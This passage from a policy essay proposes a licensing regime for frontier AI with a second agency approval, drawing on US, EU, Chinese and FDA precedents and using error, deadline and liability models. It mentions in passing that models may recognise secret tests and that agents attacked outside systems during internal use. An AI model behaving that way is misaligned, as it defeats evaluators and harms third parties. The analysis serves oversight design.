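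People with quite different politics reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order a de facto involuntary preapproval regime. AEI, a free-market think tank, opposes vetting before release more generally, arguing that it slows innovation and shields established companies from newcomers. That argument applies to a fair, published licensing law as well as to the present arrangement, so it conflicts with Conner's view that Congress should write such rules.

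Conner's proposals would add second parties from outside the executive. A president could restrict a model temporarily but would have to disclose the restriction, which a court could review and Congress might be able to override. The court is the more practical check because, under the Supreme Court's *Chadha* decision, Congress could override the president only by passing a law, which the president could veto. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the public still did not know which models the framework covers.

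### The European Union: no approval, but a power to withdraw

The EU's AI Act doesn't require anyone's approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks if a model reaches the threshold for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

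The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents and run its own evaluation. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the AI Office does nothing, the model stays on sale, which is suitable when harms build up slowly but gives little protection against a model that is dangerous as soon as it goes on sale.

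A scientific panel of independent experts can, without being asked, send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert can lead to an evaluation, but the Commission decides whether to act, so the panel has no veto. However, an official who ignored a written warning would have to explain that decision if the harm occurred.

### Private verifiers and state audits

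The FRONTIER Act would have the federal government license independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess a developer's safety measures. The licence would cover the verifier, not the developer or the model. Verifiers would report imminent dangers to the Secretary of Commerce but could not stop a model themselves.

An early version of California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have given a private body's approval more legal weight. The state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models, and a developer sued for injury or property damage could have used the certificate in its defence. Certification was voluntary, so a refusal would have made a release more expensive without preventing it. For example, a company that expected a certificate to save it £50 million in lawsuits would wait for one if the delay cost £10 million, but would release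 the model without one if the delay cost £100 million.

Private verifiers can pay for expertise that governments struggle to hire, but a developer that chooses its own verifier can avoid the strict ones, much as doctors in Shipman's time could choose who signed the second certificate. A government that licenses verifiers can limit this by withdrawing the licences of those that pass dangerous models, but identifying them is difficult when disasters are rare.

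Illinois instead requires outside audits of developers. An auditor can find and report that a company has ignored its own safety procedures, but the company does not need the auditor's approval to release a model. The emergency power in California's November 2026 report likewise applies only after the company has made its own decision.

### China's review before release

China comes closest to a straightforward release approval. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reviews the application, first through its provincial office and then nationally. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida that opposes similar vetting in the United States, says the registration process became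 a licensing regime that gives the state a veto over what AI products may output.

Much of the review concerns political content. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should check that a model refuses at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Measuring both kinds of error is good practice, whatever one thinks of the questions. But a strong veto may do nothing for public safety, because a model can pass a test of political obedience and still help someone attack a power grid.

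The two levels of review are less independent than they seem because the provincial and national offices belong to the same hierarchy. The rules also exempt companies that develop or use a model internally without offering it to the public.

| Arrangement | What it approves | Can the second body block a release? | If it does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US practice in mid-2026 | Models, and some customers | In practice, yes | Unclear; an earlier lack of objection did not protect Fable 5 |
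| American AI Security Act | Models | Yes, within 60 days | The company can deploy |
| EU AI Office | Nothing before release | No, but the Commission can order withdrawal | The model stays available |
| EU scientific panel | Nothing | No; it can send an alert | The model stays available |
| Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act | Nothing; the government licenses the verifiers | No; they report to the Secretary of Commerce | No veto applies |
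| SB 813, early version | Models, if the developer applies | No; it can withhold a certificate | The company can release without the legal protection |
| Illinois auditors | Nothing; they examine the developer | No | The release can proceed |
| Chinese regulator | Public services | Yes | The service cannot launch |

None of these arrangements is a developer licence, which a company would need before it could build an advanced model at all.

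### What drug approval can and cannot teach

Many proposals for AI licensing take the FDA as their model. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the agency, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a rule that makes permission to sell a product depend at least partly on experiments. The company that wants to sell a drug must produce the evidence, and the FDA decides whether it is good enough. Selling a drug therefore requires concurrence between the company and one agency. The FDA often consults committees of outside experts, but it can overrule them.

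The rule gives companies a reason to run tests they would otherwise skip, because a developer that needs approval will pay for evidence that its model is safe. Without the rule, a developer needs only to avoid scandal and may prefer not to find out whether its model is dangerous. This benefit depends on the regulator stating what evidence it wants, since a company can't design a trial to meet a secret standard.

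Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply copying the drug approval system would work for frontier AI. One difficulty is defining the product. A pill contains the same compound in every pharmacy, but a developer can retrain a model, give it new tools or change its instructions within days. If every change needs approval, the regulator will receive more applications than it can handle, but if few changes do, the approved model may soon differ from the one in use. The American AI Security Act uses the phrase "substantial modifications", which leaves someone to decide which changes qualify.

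Approval is also difficult because nobody has a full list of the harms to test for. Drug trials can miss a rare side effect, but doctors know roughly what illness and death look like, and can compare patients who took the drug with others who did not. With a new AI model, regulators may be unable to estimate even roughly how likely the worst outcomes are. Harm can also spread to people who never used the model, and responsibility is divided among the developer, the companies that build on the model and the people who use it. Refusing permission to the developer may not stop someone who already has the weights from using the model.

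AI and medicines also differ in law. An AI developer might claim that its software is speech, an argument a drug company can't make about a pill, although the First Amendment probably does not protect a model's weights.

The FDA's history is most useful on whether a regulator's silence should count as approval. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected or extended the time. In 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. That year, Congress began requiring the FDA's explicit approval before a new drug could be sold.

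Kelsey's persistence kept thalidomide from being approved, but under the old default, a busier or less stubborn reviewer could have let it through by doing nothing. The American AI Security Act would recreate that risk. It allows one 30-day extension, and a reviewer who still had doubts on the sixtieth day would have to make a recommendation or lose the power to stop the deployment.

A deadline can affect the quality of a review even when silence means refusal. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency has aimed to decide most applications within a set time. In 2008, Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before their deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, reviewers under pressure may approve a drug they would otherwise have questioned,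 so Congress should fund enough reviewers for AI licensing to meet whatever deadline it sets.

Drug law also offers a precedent for licensing developers as well as products. Until the 1990s, makers of vaccines and similar products in the United States needed one licence for the product and another for the factory. The FDA later combined the two licences but still inspects factories, because a safe product can be contaminated during manufacture. An AI regulator could likewise assess a company's security and internal controls every year or two, and limit model reviews to questions that require examining the model itself. The company assessments would cover the months when employees are already using a model that no outsider has seen.

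## Setting the terms of a second approval in AI licensing

Suppose Congress passed a law to license the companies that build frontier models. It could cover the companies described in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), which train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Under this hypothetical law, the company's chief executive would sign every application, and the riskiest decisions would also need a second approval from a government agency.

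| Decision | Who must agree | Agency's deadline | If the agency does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer licence, for two years | The agency | 90 days | A new company waits; an existing licence continues |
| Large training run | The company, after notifying the agency | None | Training can start |
| Wide use by employees | The company and the agency | 14 days | Use can start, but without internet access |
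| Public release on the company's own servers | The company and the agency | 30 days, with one extension of 30 | The release waits, and the company can go to a judge |
| Publication of the weights | The company and the agency | 60 days | Publication waits, and the company can go to a judge |

A model would need the agency's approval only if it was materially more capable than the company's approved models or had materially weaker safeguards. Anthropic suggests a similar trigger for publishing a new safety report. One official could still stop a model in an emergency.

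In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks that incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches might win enough votes to override a presidential veto, but expects that it would be hard to get enough for a strong AI bill.

### Which decisions need two approvals

The agency would grant developer licences on its own, after inspecting each company's security and internal controls. The best argument for involving another government body is that a president might use this power to shut out a company he disliked. The right to challenge a refusal in court would protect the company better than giving a second body a veto, which would only make refusals easier.

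A large training run would need only a notice, because there is no model to test yet. The strongest argument for requiring approval before training is that a finished model is much harder to refuse, because the owner, as at Shoreham, will already have spent most of the money. Thieves can also copy a model as soon as it exists. The notice should therefore explain how the company will protect the weights, so that the agency can enforce the security conditions of the developer licence before training begins.

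The company would need the agency's agreement before its employees could use the model widely, because a review at public release comes too late for some risks. By then, the model's agents may already have changed the company's code or reached outside systems, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), acknowledges that evaluations triggered by deployment may not show governments enough. It proposes periodic outside assessments that would include highly capable models in internal use. Anthropic proposes that companies cover their riskier internal models in a public report every six months. Both would give officials useful information, but employees could be using a new model for months before the next assessment or report.

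The best argument against requiring approval for internal use is that safety researchers have to work with a model to find out what is wrong with it. The law would therefore let a small team test the model in a closed environment without the agency's approval.

### Who reviews the model, and with what evidence

Sexton (2026) points out in *Check Before Launch* that private verifiers might be better protected from White House pressure than an agency. But they usually depend on developers for their income. Bullock (2026) warns in *Congress Should Do Something* that auditors in this position will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Assigning highly rated evaluators to companies at random, as Anthropic suggests, would weaken that incentive.

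OpenAI's proposal relies partly on private assessors. In a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) replied that such assessors are most useful when the government has more work than it can handle. There are only about five frontier developers, so a government body could do the assessments itself, perhaps sooner and more independently. It could also use classified information more easily, which is why the invented law gives the second approval to an agency.

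Someone outside the agency should still check its standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June executive order because the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money because their government contracts restrict outside work. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, but involving them in every review would take time. The invented law would have one centre examine the agency's tests each year and re-test a sample of models.

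The agency would write some of its own tests and keep the questions secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the government's testing centre. A Scale executive said that models can learn widely distributed tests, so a good score on one may mean little. A model may still recognise that it is being tested when the questions are secret, so the agency would also receive records of the model's ordinary work inside the company that built it.

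A company could object that its own staff know the model best and that a second set of tests wastes time. The second set is worth the time if it removes enough of the mistakes that the two approvers would otherwise share.

### Four designs for the same 100 releases

In the earlier example, 10 of 100 releases are bad, and each reviewer approves 20% of bad releases and 95% of acceptable ones. Here the company is the first reviewer and the agency is the second. The last column assumes that a bad release does 10B of harm, where B is the benefit of one acceptable release.

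| Design | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful refusals | Gain over one reviewer, before delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 2.0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.4 | 8.8 | 11.7 B |
| Two reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 5.9 B |
| A second reviewer who always signs | 2.0 | 4.5 | 0 |

If separate tests reduced the correlation from 0.5 to zero, they would be worth another 5.9 B, so the agency could spend up to about 7% of B on them for each of the 87.5 releases it reviews. An agency that signs every release leaves the error rates unchanged, although the public may believe that someone has checked.

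These figures leave out the losses from delay. Suppose a model is useful for 20 months before a better one replaces it, so each month of delay loses 5% of B. Delaying 87.5 releases by a month then loses about 4.4 B.

The next table subtracts this cost for review periods of 14, 30 and 90 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, the June executive order has a 30-day period, its earlier draft had 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

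| Second reviewer | Net gain after 14 days | After 30 days | After 90 days | Stops paying after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.7 B | 7.4 B | −1.4 B | 80 days |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 3.8 B | 1.5 B | −7.3 B | 40 days |
| Always signs | −2.0 B | −4.4 B | −13.1 B | Immediately |

A 30-day review is worthwhile in this example if the agency adds even moderately independent evidence. The result depends heavily on the stakes. If the harm from a bad release were only five times the benefit of a good one, an independent review would be worthwhile only if it took less than about 26 days. If the harm were 100 times the benefit, releasing models after a single review would do more harm than good, and even a very slow second review would be worthwhile.

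The agency could shorten the wait by starting its tests while employees are using the model. It would have longer to consider publication of the weights, because publication can't be reversed.

### Staff and money

The government's testing centre could not do this work reliably with its present resources. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Sexton puts it at $15 million, which is still small.

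In April, a new director lasted only days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. It has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could bring the centre more attention and money, but it would also make its findings easier for the president's staff to influence.

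If five companies each submitted eight licence applications a year, and ten specialists spent a month on each application, the reviews would occupy roughly 33 people full time. At $300,000 per person, including overheads, that would use up the centre's entire $10 million, leaving nothing for new tests, secure computers or the weeks when several companies apply at once.

A draft of the Great American AI Act, the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre. The FRONTIER Act's July text gave much of the work to a new Under Secretary but authorised no money for the office. Khan expects that, even with $100 million, a shortage of experts would be a bigger problem than the cost of computing power, because AI companies pay experts more. The agency would have to hire people from those companies, so it would need rules to keep new staff from working on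 their former employers' applications.

### What happens after a missed deadline

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June and criticised by the Institute for Security and Technology on 18 June, proposes that the most capable models undergo a government evaluation before public release. The testing centre could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". If the centre missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

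Khan argued that this is closer to advice than to a real barrier, and is weakest when the centre is busiest. Khan preferred a limited extension rather than automatic permission, but saw value in keeping a single government censor from controlling releases.

OpenAI reasonably argues that companies should not lose months because an agency lacks staff. If an independent agency failed to review a third of its applications on time, about 29 releases, including 0.7 bad ones on average, would go ahead after only the company's review. Holding them for another 30 days would lose about 1.5 B, but completing the reviews would gain about 3.9 B. If the agency never completed the reviews and silence counted as refusal, the public would lose about 21.8 B.

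An extension is therefore better than automatic approval only if the agency uses it to finish the review. Under the hypothetical law, a company still waiting after 60 days could ask a judge to allow the release, and the agency would have to justify blocking it.

### Legal limits on a ban before publication

A law that stops a company from releasing a model might also restrict speech. US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, or bans imposed before publication. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. National security alone did not justify a ban. In the strictest cases, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

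Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that a licence for AI models would probably face a less severe test. They distinguish an outright ban on publishing particular information from an administrative prior restraint, under which people need a permit before they speak. Courts can accept such a permit system if it has four safeguards:

- clear standards for approval and refusal
- a prompt decision
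- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The invented law tries to meet all four requirements. It would publish the dangerous abilities that justify a refusal but keep the test questions secret. It would set deadlines and let companies go to court, where the agency would have to prove its case. If the government made the secret framework under the June executive order compulsory, the framework would probably have trouble meeting the requirement for clear standards.

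The First Amendment may not protect model weights. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a licence requirement for publishing his encryption program, and a federal court treated his source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Mark and Scher expect similar protection for the algorithms that engineers write to train models. They think weights are different because weights instruct a machine and nobody discusses billions of numbers one by one. They also expect courts to protect text that users produce with a model as the users' own speech. The Supreme Court has not settled any of these questions.

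The purpose of the agency's tests could also affect what the law requires. If the agency refuses a model because of the information the model gives, such as instructions for a biological weapon, a court may apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Courts review a rule less strictly if it does not depend on the content of speech, and such a rule may not need all four safeguards.

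A 2010 Supreme Court decision helps the government. It upheld a ban on training listed terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher think a court would more readily accept the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons than the more abstract danger of losing control of AI. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt dangerous AI development, so he may be inclined to see such laws as valid. But the paper cautiously advises planning for strong First Amendment protection.

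### Who can overrule the agency, and who checks it

Under the invented law, a judge could overturn a refusal but the president could not. The best argument for letting the president approve a refused model is that he answers to voters and may know of a military need that the agency doesn't. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, he could probably dismiss the head of the agency anyway. The law should therefore require any new head who reverses a refusal to publish the reasons, which would at least make political pressure easier to see.

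Anthropic's framework suggests other ways to limit an agency's power. One is to let it act only through a lawsuit, except that in urgent cases it could issue temporary orders, which would lapse unless a court upheld them. Another is to let it act only on listed failures, such as a missing evaluation or a finding by the company or its outside evaluator that a model poses a significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of the danger. This second limit would make it harder to punish a company for political reasons, but the agency couldn't stop a model if the company and the evaluator had made the same mistake. The invented law lets the agency rely on its own tests because the agency's main purpose is to find such mistakes.

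The research centre would re-test a random sample of both approved and refused models. The refused models are needed to measure how often the agency blocks a good one. The agency would also publish its reasons for each decision, leaving out details that could help an attacker. Planted faults, like those used to test other reviewers, could show whether the agency's staff still read the files.

### Staged release, liability and recall

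A company can release a model to a few customers before releasing it to everyone. Sexton recommends giving it first to trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. Suppose that 5% of customers get each model first, that this reveals half of the bad models without any false alarms, and that harm is proportional to the number of customers. Of the two bad releases that pass the company's review, one does its full harm and the other does only 5% of its full harm. The early release therefore prevents 9.5 B of harm, before subtracting losses from delay. This is nearly as much as an independent veto prevents, and more than a veto with a correlation of 0.5 does.

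Staged release works less well if the model itself or a single user, such as a terrorist among the first 5% of customers, can do most of the damage. The trial may also end before the danger appears. Staged release is therefore a good substitute for a second veto when failures are frequent and limited, such as bad medical advice. For rarer and larger harms, it is safer for the agency to use the early stage as evidence when it decides whether to allow wider release.

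Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. It doesn't require an agency to predict the harm, and it can apply to internal use as well as public release. It also gives the company a reason to use information that officials lack. But a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth £100 billion would earn £5 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of causing £1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is £10 billion, but the company expects to pay only £1 billion, so it gains by going ahead. Khan adds that compensation cannot undo a catastrophe, and that OpenAI's proposal does not specify the standard of care a company would have to meet.

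A recall can work well while the company controls access to the model. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* uses the word for the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic could switch both models off because customers used them through systems it controlled. Even then, a recall helps only if someone notices the danger in time, and it can't undo what the model has already done.

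A recall fails for published weights because the company may not know who has copies, and it can't monitor the copies or switch them off. Khan notes that incident reporting fails for the same reason. If 10,000 people downloaded the weights and 99% obeyed an order to delete them, 100 people would still have copies and could make more. They would probably include the people the order was meant to stop.

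Publishing weights also has large benefits. Independent researchers can study the model, and small companies can adapt it without the developer's permission. Before publishing, a company could get some of the research benefit by giving selected outsiders supervised access. The agency could then use their findings to decide whether to allow publication, at a point when the company could still withdraw the model.
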